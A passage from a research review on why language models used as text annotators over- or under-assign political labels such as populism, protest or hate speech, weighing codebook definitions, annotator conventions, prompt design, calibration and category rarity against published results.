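*Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) found no consistent effect of instruction tuning either. It compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, which fills in text in several places at once instead of writing from left to right. Tuning raised the overall F1 from 22.7 to 39.5 out of 100 on toxic comments, lowered it from 11.4 to 9.1 on the topics of European laws, and barely changed it on human-rights cases. The researchers had also calibrated both versions on separate labelled data before scoring, which would have removed some of any lean in either version.

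It is hard to find false-positive rates for contested political categories from both a base model and its tuned version. The closest published case is the Cox's Bazar comparison of the base and tuned versions of Llama 2, in which both over-assigned most of the codes.

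## Third explanation: codebooks and annotators use the words differently

In ordinary English, a parent who wants a child to become a doctor has an aspiration, but the sociologists in Cox's Bazar coded concrete plans like this separately from aspirations. A model that used the word in its everyday sense would over-assign secular aspirations even if it interpreted every parent correctly. This could happen with or without chat tuning.

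Halterman and Keith make the political version of this argument in *Codebook LLMs* (2025). The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, excludes labour strikes from its definition of "protest", but CAMEO, a scheme for coding events in the news, includes them. A model that learned the word from articles about strikes would over-count protests under the Consortium's definition but not under CAMEO's. This could happen if the analyst gave the model only the category's name, or if the model had the whole codebook in its prompt but still labelled by the background concept.

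Suppose that a model applies the everyday sense perfectly. If B is the set of texts that fit the everyday sense and C the set that fit the codebook, then

q/π = P(B) / P(C)

The ratio is above 1 and the model over-assigns a label when the codebook's meaning is narrower than the everyday one, but the same model under-assigns when the codebook's meaning is broader. The explanation can therefore account for errors in both directions, provided that someone compares the two meanings before looking at the counts.

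"Annotation conventions" can mean the written rules and unwritten habits of the coders who produced the reference labels, though, or the habits of the annotators whose labels trained the model, perhaps years earlier and for another purpose. If the mismatch is with the codebook, the same model should do better under a codebook closer to everyday usage. But changing the codebook won't remove habits the model has learned from its annotators. Most of the evidence concerns the codebook.

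### Models with the whole codebook in the prompt

In that paper, and at greater length in its 2024 preprint, Halterman and Keith tested small open models on three real codebooks. The first has 8 categories for American protest events, the second has 12 for political violence in Pakistan, and the third, from the Manifesto Project, has 142 for statements in party manifestos. They rewrote each codebook in a standard format that gives every category a label, a definition, clarifications of what to include and exclude, and sometimes examples. They then gave each model the whole codebook, followed by the text to label.

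They had hoped for F1 scores above 0.7. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, the two models they tested fully, reached at most 0.65 on the American protests, 0.57 on the Pakistan data and 0.21 on the manifestos. Assigning the most common label to every American event would have scored 0.51.

To find out why, Halterman and Keith devised seven behavioural tests, four of which need no human labels. These four check whether the model returns only permitted labels, can name a category when shown its definition, can label the codebook's examples, and gives the same answers when the categories are reordered. Three of the four models they started with did well on the first three tests, but all were sensitive to the order. They dropped the fourth, OLMo-7B, because it did so badly.

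The other three tests check more directly whether models use the codebook's meanings. In one, the researchers added a note to a category saying that it did not apply if the document mentioned an elephant, and added "And we also support elephants" to the document. A model that follows the codebook should withdraw the label only when both additions are present. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B did poorly. In another test, the researchers replaced the category names with uninformative ones such as LABEL_1, and in the last, they shuffled the real names among the definitions. A model working only from the definitions would have scored the same as before, but both models scored worse.

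The shuffled names are a harsh test, since a human coder who had to write "riot" for every assassination would make mistakes too. The uninformative names are a fairer test, but a drop in performance there could just mean that a good name adds something to a short definition. A third result is stronger evidence. When Halterman and Keith removed parts of the Pakistan codebook piece by piece, Mistral-7B did better with the names alone than with the names and their definitions. It still did best with the full codebook, so the clarifications and examples helped somewhat.

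The researchers also read samples of Mistral-7B's answers and sorted them into six groups: correct, wrong human label, faulty document, failure to use a permitted label, mistake of meaning or reasoning, and other. Mistakes of meaning or reasoning made up 50 percent of the 24 Pakistan answers, 26 percent of the 50 on American protests and 29 percent of the 62 on manifestos. On the manifestos, the model failed to give a single permitted label 45 percent of the time, which is unrelated to how it understands the concepts. In one mistake of meaning, the model labelled a sentence in favour of education funding as pro-welfare, though the codebook's welfare category "excludes education". In another, it labelled an event described with the word "rally" as a rally, although the event fitted the definition of a demonstration.

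### Where the extra labels went

None of this shows that the models over-assigned any label. But the preprint reports Mistral-7B's precision and recall for each label, and dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of the model's count to the coders' count. The table lists that ratio next to a rough comparison of each label's codebook meaning with its everyday meaning.

| Label | Codebook's meaning compared with everyday use | Precision | Recall | Model's count ÷ coders' count |
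|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | Broader: includes unknown attackers injuring a woman and her son | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Assassination | Broader: includes any body found with bullet wounds | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Government attack on civilians | Narrower: leaves out violence at protests | 0.09 | 0.47 | About 5 |
| Protest | Narrower: marches and rallies have their own labels | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.03 |

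The first three rows match what the explanation predicts. "Terrorism" is among the most contested political labels, and the model used it less than half as often as the coders did, apparently because the coders' rules define it more broadly than most people would.

The model also over-assigns "protest", though the total doesn't show it. Of the 1,009 American events, the coders called 647 protests. The model missed about 136 of those and wrongly gave the label to about 153 of the other 362, or some 42 percent. This is what one would expect if the model treats a march or a rally as also a protest. The category is so common that the missed cases nearly cancel the wrongly added ones in the total.

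These comparisons have a weakness, because nobody measured the everyday meanings independently, and it's easy to find a difference that fits the explanation after seeing the counts. "Riot" fits less well, because the codebook's definition is broader than everyday use in one respect and narrower in another. It includes clashes between two groups as well as crowds that turn violent, but puts most clashes with the police under another label. The model used "riot" 0.4 times as often as the coders. Tai and Li's model, tested on a balanced sample, under-used the label for government attacks on civilians, so a codebook doesn't seem to determine the direction of the error for every model.

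Halterman and Keith tuned each model on examples that combined the codebook, a text and the coders' label. Mistral-7B's F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.82 on Pakistan, from 0.65 to 0.72 on the American protests and from 0.15 to 0.38 on the manifestos. So the Pakistan texts, at least, contain enough information to apply the coders' distinctions, which the untuned model lacked. But the gain can't be credited to definitions alone, because 20,978 labelled examples also teach a model how common each label is and how to format an answer.

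### Counting protests without defining them

Halterman and Keith's later paper is about labelling with a missing or incomplete codebook, as when an over-optimistic analyst asks only "protest: yes/no". They divide labelling errors into two types. A scoring error occurs when an annotator misapplies a complete definition. A conceptualization error occurs when the definition leaves something open, so that even a perfect annotator may give a label the researcher didn't want.

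Human coders used to force researchers to fill such gaps in their definitions by asking, in the first week of coding, whether a strike counts as a protest or how many people make one. The published codebooks record different decisions. ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protest, requires at least three participants who appear in person and leaves out hunger strikes by individuals, while CAMEO has a subclass for hunger strikes. A language model given a one-word definition produces labels anyway, so the researcher may never find out that there was a decision to make.

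The paper simulates how an incomplete codebook affects a study's conclusions. A hypothetical political scientist studies how peaceful protests affect the vote against the government. In the simulation, peaceful protests raise that vote and violent events lower it. The complete codebook excludes violent events, while the incomplete one doesn't mention violence, so annotators include them. The researchers generated 10,000 machine labels with varying amounts of random error and 1,000 flawless expert labels, then used the expert labels to correct the estimate statistically. They repeated this 250 times.

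With the complete codebook, the corrected estimates centred on the true effect and became more precise as machine errors fell. The estimates stayed wrong with the incomplete codebook, even when machine errors fell to zero. The correction couldn't fix this because the experts had followed the same codebook.

Under the simulation's settings, about 14.4 percent of documents describe a peaceful protest that meets every condition, and another 5 percent describe violent events. An annotator who applies the incomplete codebook without error labels both groups, or 19.4 percent of documents. That is about 1.35 times the share the researcher intended, and a better model would reproduce this over-assignment more closely.

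This demonstrates a logical point using invented data and no language model. It also assumes that every text has one correct label under a complete codebook. Halterman and Keith acknowledge that this assumption excludes purely interpretive categories, which some scholars would say include populism.

### Fifty-six codes for party manifestos

Halterman and Keith's models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, and far better ones now exist. In *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, Li and Fang (2026) test eight commercial models, a cheaper and a stronger one from each of four developers. They built their benchmark, ManifestoBench, from the Manifesto Project's data. It contains 150,000 sentences or parts of sentences from 513 manifestos in 32 languages. Trained coders had labelled each with one of 56 codes, which are grouped into seven policy domains such as the economy or welfare.

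The four cheaper models matched the coders' exact code for 21.1 to 34.3 percent of the sentences. The four stronger models, tested on a subset of 30,000, matched it for 30.9 to 48.4 percent and chose the right domain for 53.1 to 65.4 percent. Random guessing would match the exact code 1.8 percent of the time. Human coding is an imperfect standard, since in two older exercises coders matched a master coding on only about 47 and 60 percent of the units.

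All eight models shared the same commonest confusion. They read statements that the coders had filed under "anti-growth economy" as "environmental protection".

| Developer's models | Cheaper model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 50.6% | 60.8% |
| Gemini | 45.5% | 64.2% |
| Qwen | 37.7% | 60.2% |
| Mistral | 40.2% | 39.7% |

The figures are the share of "anti-growth" sentences that each model coded as environmental protection. In three of the four families, the stronger model did this more often, even though it was more accurate overall. Errors caused by poor reading should become less common as models improve, so the increase suggests that the stronger models have a better grasp of ordinary usage, in which a call to limit growth for the sake of the forests is about the environment. Alternatively, weaker models spread their mistakes over many codes, and as the less plausible mistakes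 disappear, the remaining ones may be concentrated in the most similar code.

The other frequent confusions go in different directions. The Manifesto Project's scheme uses "equality" for general principles and "welfare state expansion" for concrete measures. Qwen3.8 Max coded 21.1 percent of equality sentences as welfare expansion, and Mistral Medium 3.5 coded 18.8 percent that way, so both erred toward the more concrete label. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite erred toward the vaguer one when it coded 34.3 percent of economic growth sentences as "economic goals", the code for economic aims that the manifesto leaves unspecified. Mistral Medium also coded a quarter of democracy sentences as government efficiency. So the models show no general bias toward abstract or contested labels, at least in this task.

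The models couldn't have over-assigned every label here, because each sentence gets exactly one code, so every wrong code adds one to some category and takes one from another. Li and Fang also sampled heavily from the rare codes, so their results don't show how far a model's totals would be off in a real collection of manifestos.

It is unclear how much of this is a failure to follow definitions, because the models didn't see most of them. The prompt listed the titles of the 56 codes, with some short rules and eight examples, but left out the full definitions in the coders' handbook. For a code whose title is just "Anti-Growth Economy: Positive", the models had little to go on besides ordinary usage. But the prompt did explain how equality differs from welfare expansion, and two of the strongest models still confused them in about a fifth of cases. In pilot runs, Li and Fang attached the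 entire handbook and saw no improvement, though they don't report figures.

Training on labels again improved accuracy more than instructions did. ManifestoBERTa, an older and much smaller model that the Manifesto Project trained on its coders' work, got the exact code right for 51.9 percent of sentences outside its training data. The best of the cheaper commercial models got 33.7 percent on the same sentences. Li and Fang did not compare ManifestoBERTa with the stronger commercial models.

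### Models that follow the wrong definition

*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) found that changing a word's definition in the prompt makes a large difference to how models label text, which would be surprising if they clung to the word's everyday meaning. The Caltech researchers gave nine models comments from five collections that other researchers had labelled for toxicity, offensive language or hate speech. Their plain-language account, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), illustrates how the definitions differ. "You are awful at this" may count as toxic in an online game, where the category covers disruptive behaviour, but it isn't hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group.

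In the key experiment, the models received a definition from the wrong collection. With narrow definitions, which require an attack on people for their race, religion or the like, the share of comments they labelled was 7 to 12 percentage points too low. With broad definitions, it was 9 to 13 points too high. The models' stated confidence stayed between 85 and 91 percent, so it gave no sign that the definition was unsuitable. This is the most direct evidence in the debate that definitions affect over-assignment, because the researchers changed only the definition and the share of labelled comments changed with it.

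The same paper also reports a finding that seems to show the opposite. When a model had mislabelled a comment after being given only the category's name, adding the correct definition, examples or both fixed the error only 34.8 percent of the time. It fixed 20.8 percent of the errors made with more than 90 percent confidence. A sequence of three prompts, ending in an explicit request to reconsider, fixed only 18.7 percent.

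Both can be true, because the share of comments labelled is separate from the label each comment gets. The paper's averages allow a rough estimate of how many errors a definition fixes. Given only the name, the models mislabelled about 20 comments in 100. Adding the correct definition changed about 11 labels and raised accuracy by about 2 points, so it must have fixed 6 or 7 errors and created 4 or 5 new ones. About 13 of the original 20 errors remained. A definition seems to change mostly the labels of borderline comments, as a shift in the criterion would, and not those of comments the model already labelled with high confidence. If the high-confidence comments include a whole category of near-misses, such as insults that the model labels as hate speech, the over-labelling in that category will persist. Some of the remaining errors may also be faulty human labels, which no definition could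 fix.

The kind of definition probably matters too. The definitions that Casanova and colleagues swapped in were all familiar, since the web is full of discussions of hate speech and toxic gamers, so the prompt only had to select a meaning the model had already learned. By contrast, the Pakistan codebook's rule that a crowd fighting the police isn't a riot is specific to one project, and shuffled names match nobody's usage. The Caltech team's results offer some support for this reading. The team asked each model to explain toxicity or hate speech in its own words and measured how close the explanation came to a collection's definition. Within a collection, models whose explanations were closer tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.41 over 54 model-collection pairs). One wrong definition gave slightly better accuracy than the right ones, 82.6 percent against 82.0.

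A third possibility is that failures to follow a codebook are limited to older and smaller models. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao 2026) tested models on 1,244 items in which the prompt gives a word a new meaning. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8 percent of them and GPT-5.6-terra on 95 percent, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63 percent. When the redefinition was removed, the two GPT models used the usual meaning about 98 percent of the time. This suggests that the strongest models can set aside a word's everyday meaning when given a simple instruction to do so.

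Models have much more trouble when they aren't shown a word's special meaning. Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, then asked questions about passages that used the words without defining them. GPT-6-astra was wrong on 36.5 percent of questions about common words with a new meaning, 12.7 percent of those about made-up words, and 4.2 percent of those about words in their usual sense. Asking again seldom helped, and 41 percent of DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors were identical in all ten repeat answers.

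The source's own definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 70 to 97 percent, while a definition that the model wrote from its general knowledge raised it to only 71. In real commercial contracts, the source's definition fixed only about half of the errors. In one case that it fixed, the contract used "Trademarks" only for the names in a particular list, but GPT-5.6-terra had applied the clause to a similar name outside the list.

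Chalkidis and colleagues' short prompt on populism leaves a model in much the same position. Its few lines about anti-elitism don't include the students' rule about attacks on journalists, so a model that follows those lines exactly could still label every attack on the press as populist. If this explanation is right, the newest models over-assign because the prompt omits rules that the coders knew, and adding those rules should remove most of the excess. Jung and colleagues got better results with longer instructions, which suggests this but doesn't prove it.

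The Cox's Bazar results are harder to explain this way, since those prompts contained definitions, exclusions and worked examples. The models were old, which may be the whole reason. But a model can also fail to apply a clear definition for reasons that have little to do with its age. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, redefined words in 870 pairs and then used them in a sentence. Depending on the sentence, the redefinition held, weakened or reversed. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of translation, found that models often adopted a supplied meaning even when told to ignore it. When the prompt said that a word "may mean" something rather than "means" it, the models relied more on whether the sentence supported that meaning. Codebooks often use words like "may" and "usually", and speeches often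 use "the people" and "the elite" in their ordinary senses, so both the codebook's wording and the speech itself could easily weaken a definition. Nobody seems to have tested this on political labels.

Good agreement with the coders doesn't prove that a model used their definitions, either. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (2026) argues that a model can reach the right codes by a shortcut, and uses the Cox's Bazar interviews as an example. The language models' errors there depended on the interviewees' characteristics for ten of the nineteen codes, compared with only one for a classifier trained on the sociologists' labels. A difference in definitions could cause this if refugees and local residents tended to make different kinds of statements that almost fit a code. It could equally come from the models' assumptions about refugees, in which case a better codebook wouldn't help.

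### Annotators whose labels train a model

The people who labelled a model's training data may also have had their own conventions, which the model could then apply in every later task. The clearest case is a small Polish model that rates how positive or negative a text is, from 0 to 100. Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues audited this model in *High risk of political bias in black box emotion inference models* (2025). Their own laboratory had trained it on the ratings of 20 annotators.

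Researchers gave a model the names of well-known Polish politicians, both alone and in otherwise identical sentences. Names from the opposition Civic Coalition scored 5.8 points higher than names from the party then in power. Party and gender together explained 66.5 percent of the variation between names. The researchers then removed every training text that mentioned these politicians and retrained the model. The gap between the two parties fell to 1.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero with only 22 politicians.

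The training texts about those politicians were therefore responsible for much of the bias. Plisiecki and colleagues attribute it to the annotators, who they think rated tweets about a politician partly by their own politics. However, removing a tweet removes both its wording and its rating, so the retraining can't show which one caused the bias. The researchers reply that the average rating of the tweets mentioning each politician did not explain the gap. But that average comes from the annotators' own ratings, so if these were biased by party, the bias should have shown up there too. The annotators' politics are also only partly known, because only 15 of the 20 answered a survey afterwards. The researchers describe the survey results as consistent with the bias but tentative.

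Annotators could plausibly do this, since party names also swayed the Austrian coders in the party-cue experiment. A model trained on such labels would learn to use the party's name as a cue.

Labels for racism vary with the labeller's own experience. *Agree to Disagree?* surveyed crowd workers about marginalization and had them label texts for racism. Workers who were affected by marginalization, or aware of it, differed systematically from others in how they labelled the texts. In a second study, giving language models personas also changed their labels significantly. If developers tune a model on hate-speech labels from one group of workers, that group's threshold for "racist" could become the model's default. Researchers whose coders have a different threshold would then record over-assignment or under-assignment.

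That chain is much longer for a chat model than for the Polish classifier. The classifier learned directly from 20 people's ratings, while a chat model labels populism or racism after training on a huge mixture of text, instructions and preferences, and such labels are at most a small part of that mixture. Casanova and colleagues could not say which stage of training gave their nine models a fixed idea of toxicity, because all nine had been through instruction tuning. The personas changed how already trained models behaved, but did not show whose labels had shaped those models.

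## Fourth explanation: the prompt, the answer options and the rarity of the category

Rewording a prompt can change how often a model applies a label, even when the model, the texts and the definition stay the same. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested a model on the same annotation task in several wordings meant to be equivalent. Swapping in synonyms moved the results by about 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Turning verbs into nouns moved them by 16.5 points, and rearranging the clauses moved them by 8 to 28 points, depending on the wording used for comparison. Some of the excess in political labels may therefore come from how researchers word the prompt.

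Four features of a set-up could lead a model to assign a label too often. A prompt that mentions only one label may suggest that the label applies. If the list of labels has no "none of these" option, the model has to pick one. The model may favour some answers before it is given any text. And when a category is rare, ordinary errors inflate its count even if the model has no bias.

### Questions about a single label

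The question "Is this speech populist?" names one possible answer, while "Is this speech populist, nationalist or neither?" names three. If naming a single answer worked as a hint, models should say yes too often to the first kind of question. In Braun's tests on legal texts, models mostly said yes too rarely in English. The German results show that the format alone predicts little, because its effect differed between models. On 755 German contract clauses, GPT-4o called 17 percent valid when it had to choose between "valid" and "void", and 37 percent when it was asked only whether the clause was valid. The same change lowered Llama 3.1 8B's share from 59 percent to 5 percent.

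*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also finds that some models lean strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no. So the yes-or-no format can't be the general cause of the excess. Researchers can work around it by combining a model's answers to opposite versions of a question. Huang found that, at least for moral dilemmas, this gave much the same judgement as two methods that avoid yes-or-no answers.

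Asking about labels one at a time also means that choosing one doesn't rule out the others, and this effect doesn't depend on any hint. In the Cox's Bazar study, each of the 19 codes had its own prompt, so a model could attach all of them to one answer. With a false-positive rate of 5 percent per code, an answer that fit none of the codes would still receive 0.95 codes on average. A prompt that allowed only one code per answer would have capped the number at one.

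### Lists without a "none of these" option

A list creates the reverse problem if it has no option for text that fits none of the labels. Chalkidis and colleagues included "no populism", so a missing option can't explain their result. If they had offered only anti-elitism, people-centrism and both, a model that followed instructions would have labelled every one of Trump's sentences populist.

Including a "none-of-them" option doesn't guarantee that models will use it. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) describes an experiment that removed the correct answer from multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, about short children's stories, GPT-4 and Claude 3 both chose the correct answer about 98 percent of the time when it was present. When "none-of-them" replaced it, GPT-4 chose that option 80 percent of the time and Claude 3 chose it 50 percent of the time,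 compared with 96 percent for people.

The researchers also removed the correct answer without offering any alternative, and checked by hand whether the model objected. GPT-4 objected 41 percent of the time, so the explicit option roughly doubled its success. Claude 3 objected 60 percent of the time and did slightly worse with the option.

The models did much worse with long lists. When they sorted bank customers' queries into 77 types, none of the five chose "none-of-them" more than about 2 percent of the time after the correct type was removed. Some of the remaining types may have fitted nearly as well, which would make those choices more reasonable than they seem. The models also date from 2024. Still, a political codebook with dozens of codes and a residual category looks more like the bank's list than the children's stories.

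Models can also choose the residual category too often. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) reports that models labelling Bengali social media posts gave fallback answers such as "No", "Neutral" or "Other" to most of the posts that people had marked as hateful. They missed about 37 of 46 hateful posts on average, and about 26 of 35 sarcastic ones. Adding a "none of these" option to reduce over-assignment could therefore lead models to miss posts that do belong in a category.

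A residual category is difficult partly because it has no content of its own. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) tested models on types of armed attack. Gemini 3 Flash reached an F1 of 0.95 on bombings without any examples, but no zero-shot model got above 0.09 on the type that coders had marked "Unknown". Models trained on the coders' labels reached 0.61 and 0.65 on that type. Coders have to decide how much uncertainty justifies "Unknown", just as they have to decide how slight a trace of populism still counts as none, and a short prompt rarely includes the threshold they chose.

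### Answers that start with a lead

To measure and remove a model's label prior, Zhao and colleagues introduced a simple method called contextual calibration. The researcher keeps the whole prompt but replaces the text with something empty, such as "N/A", and records the probability the model gives to each label. Then, for each real text, the researcher divides every label's probability by the one recorded for the empty input and picks the label with the highest result:

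adjusted score for label k = P(k | real text) / P(k | empty input)

Zhao and colleagues used one prompt that asked GPT-3 whether film reviews were positive or negative. When the review was just "N/A", GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8 percent. In their main tests, they averaged the results from three empty inputs because the choice of input affects the result somewhat.

Suppose a model given a populism prompt but no speech assigns a probability of 0.70 to "yes" and 0.30 to "no". The table shows how calibration affects the model's output for two real speeches.

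| | Raw "yes" | Raw "no" | "Yes" ÷ 0.70 | "No" ÷ 0.30 | "Yes" after rescaling to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 1.33 | 0.39 |
| Speech B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.14 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Speech A loses the label and speech B keeps it. With two labels, the procedure is equivalent to moving the threshold for "yes" from 0.50 to the probability of "yes" for the empty input, here 0.70, so it changes only the model's criterion.

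This was often enough for GPT-3. In one film-review prompt, the usual threshold of 0.50 produced many false positives, while a threshold of 0.68 would have made the model 94 percent accurate. On the fourteen encyclopedia topics, GPT-3 chose "book" much more often than "artist". Calibration raised the largest version's accuracy on those topics from 22.0 to 59.7 percent with no examples in the prompt, but it made no difference on one set of sentence pairs.

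The "book" result also shows why this explanation and the first can both be true. GPT-3 probably acquired its preference for common words in pretraining, but the preference affected the labels only because the prompt made the model write their names. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes some of a model's bias to the prompt, such as the number and order of the examples, and some to how often the label words occurred in pretraining. Reif and Schwartz likewise trace label bias to both. Removing an excess by calibration therefore shows that a prior contributed to it, but not where the model got that prior.

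### When an empty text should lean towards no

Contextual calibration assumes that a model should give every label equal probability when the text is empty. This is reasonable for classifying reviews as positive or negative. But *LAMPO* (2024) points out that an empty text contains no hate speech, so a model is right to lean towards "non-hate" when given "N/A".

This is a serious problem for political labels, because the correction can create the excess it was meant to remove. Suppose the model gives "hate speech" a probability of 0.10 on the empty input. Calibration then lowers the threshold for the label to 0.10 and raises the probability for a post that scored 0.20 to 0.69. The same would happen with populism, racism or extremism, because an empty text contains none of them either.

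Later methods replace the empty input with something closer to the real task. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) uses random words drawn from the texts to be labelled. *Batch Calibration* (2023) notes that "N/A" can carry meaning. For example, a model tends to predict that "N/A" follows from "N/A" because the two are identical. The paper instead averages the model's probabilities over a batch of real texts and uses that average as the prior. But if only 5 percent of the texts are populist, a good model's average for that label will be low because populism is rare, and dividing by it will again push up the number of texts labelled populist.

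*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that most methods handle only single-token labels, and "anti-elitism" is probably longer than one token. Its own method adjusts for label length before calibrating. The original procedure can't be used with many commercial models because users don't have access to their probabilities.

Correcting for the prior would fix only one kind of error, even if the prior were estimated perfectly. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) shows that such corrections only shift the boundary between labels, so a model that confidently labels every attack on journalists as populist would still do so.

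Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, tested calibration outside politics by having models decide whether short extracts from computer logs showed a fault. Exactly half did, so the assumption of an even split was correct, but neither contextual nor batch calibration consistently brought the models' yes and no answers closer to balance. Adding three similar extracts with their correct labels to the prompt worked better.

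### Examples and prompt styles in four political tasks

Examples in the prompt carry information about how common a label is, even if the researcher doesn't intend it. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often among the examples, and favoured those that appeared last even more. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90 percent of new reviews negative.

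McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, tested several such choices on political text. They ran six open models on four tasks: how far speakers in the Council of the EU approved of a proposal, whether sentences from the European Parliament described environmental harm, whether economic news was positive or negative, and which of eight topics a New Zealand parliamentary speech was about. They varied the model, its size, the style of the prompt and whether the prompt included examples. They kept the hardware and codebooks the same.

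A different model did best on each of the four tasks, and no prompting method was best throughout. Adding examples raised DeepSeek R1's average F1 by about 0.05 but lowered it by about 0.04 for GPT OSS and about 0.03 for Qwen 3, the two models that had done best without examples. On the environmental task, telling Llama 3.1 that it was an expert political scientist cut its F1 from 0.57 to 0.23, while asking it instead to reason step by step raised it to 0.64. But step-by-step reasoning lowered DeepSeek R1's F1 on economic news from 0.71 to 0.47. McLaren and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

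Some of the larger prompt effects may come from answer formatting. Qwen 2.5 labelled 73 percent of the economic news correctly, yet its F1 was 0.365, half of what that accuracy would normally give with two labels. This is probably because the model sometimes returned answers outside the permitted list, and the scoring counted each as an extra label with an F1 of zero. If so, a prompt that makes a model return more invalid answers would appear to damage its judgement.

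Only 10.8 percent of the sentences in the environmental task describe environmental harm, but two of the codebook's four examples for that question do. Adding these examples raised recall relative to precision in at least five of the six models, and lowered their accuracy by 1 to 6 points. Qwen 2.5's precision fell from 0.81 to 0.70, while its recall rose from 0.63 to 0.79. This would be expected if the examples made the models use the rare label more often. The published scores average over the labels, and possibly over follow-up questions too, so they can suggest that the models used the label more, but not how often they used it.

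If that reading is right, showing a model equal numbers of positive and negative cases, as is usually advised, will tend to make it over-assign rare labels. The codebook's examples could also have broadened what the models classify as environmental harm, which would have the same effect.

*Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024) provides further evidence that the prompt affects labelling, based on 362,928 annotations from three older models. Each task had 16 prompts, one for each combination of four yes-or-no design choices. Asking a model to explain its answers made it follow the format more reliably but also changed how often it used each label. Ashwin and colleagues asked for explanations in their Cox's Bazar study, so this could have affected their counts, though nobody has checked in which direction.

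Each component of a prompt seems to have a small average effect. Nakamura and colleagues compared 64 versions of a prompt and found that explicit classification rules improved agreement with human coders the most, by about 0.03. Standard wording for the labels added about 0.016, and giving the model a role added about 0.013. Classification rules are part of the codebook, so their larger effect fits the third explanation better than this one.

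### Ordinary errors on a rare category

Finally, the rarity of a category can lead to over-assignment even without suggestive wording or a label prior. As the prevalence formula shows, a model that mislabels the same share of texts inside and outside a category will over-count that category if it covers less than half of the texts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an extreme case from content moderation. If 0.1 percent of items break a rule, and a model finds 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of the rest, it reports 1.9 times the true share, and more than half of the items it flags do not break the rule.

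The rarity of populist sentences could explain the clearest case of over-assignment in political text. GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 0.85 on Trump's neutral sentences. If 7.4 percent of the sentences were populist, a model that mislabelled 25 percent of the neutral sentences and 25 percent of the populist ones would get the same score. It would call about 28 percent of all sentences populist, nearly four times the true share, even though its criterion would be zero, meaning that it had no bias towards either label. So an excess of this size doesn't show that GPT-4.1 is biased towards the populist label.

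The same reasoning partly explains the conflict between the two populism studies. About a third of the twelve speeches are populist by the coders' scores. A model with 25 percent errors in both directions would count 42 percent as populist, a much smaller excess than for the sentences. But most of the set-ups that scored speeches found too few populist ones, and rarity can't produce an under-count without a lean towards "no" or a compressed scale.

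Rarity also doesn't explain why a capable model would misread a quarter of the neutral sentences. The cause could be a broad everyday concept of populism, a missing rule about journalists or a cue such as Trump's style. Any of these would distort the total only slightly if populism were common. The prevalence formula explains how moderate errors become a large excess, so it is compatible with any of the other explanations.

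If the error rates are known, the excess is easy to remove. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that looks for authoritarian leanings in models' answers, uses a second model to label those answers and then corrects the observed share q:

estimated true share = (q − F) / (T − F)

For the model in the earlier example, with T = 0.90 and F = 0.10, an observed share of 14 percent gives (0.14 − 0.10)/0.80, which is the true share of 5 percent. But when a label is rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can distort the corrected estimate considerably. If the real rate is 12 percent and the researcher believes it is 10, the observed share rises to 15.9 percent and the corrected estimate to 7.4 percent, almost 50 percent too high. Researchers can easily make this mistake when they measure the error rates on one collection and apply them to another with more near-misses.

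A direct test of this route would keep the model, prompt and kinds of text fixed and vary only the share of texts that fit the label. No study of a contested political category seems to have done this.

### From wrong labels to wrong conclusions

Most researchers count labels to compare groups, such as parties or countries. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a model's labels lead to wrong conclusions in such comparisons. They use "hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of how the researcher set up the model, deliberately or not. They took 37 annotation tasks from published work, including stance, ideology and hate speech, and collected 13 million labels from 18 models with several prompts per task. One of the 2,361 hypotheses they tested was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than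 Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels.

| Labels from | Found a difference that the human labels didn't show | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
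| Random guessing | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The first column covers hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover those for which they did. The overall risk is half the sum of the three columns, so the often-quoted 31 percent weights both kinds of hypothesis equally, however many there are of each.

These are errors about differences between groups, and a "false positive" here isn't a text with an undeserved label. The two are related, though. If a model has the same T and F in both groups, the prevalence formula gives

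difference in labelled shares = (T − F) × difference in true shares

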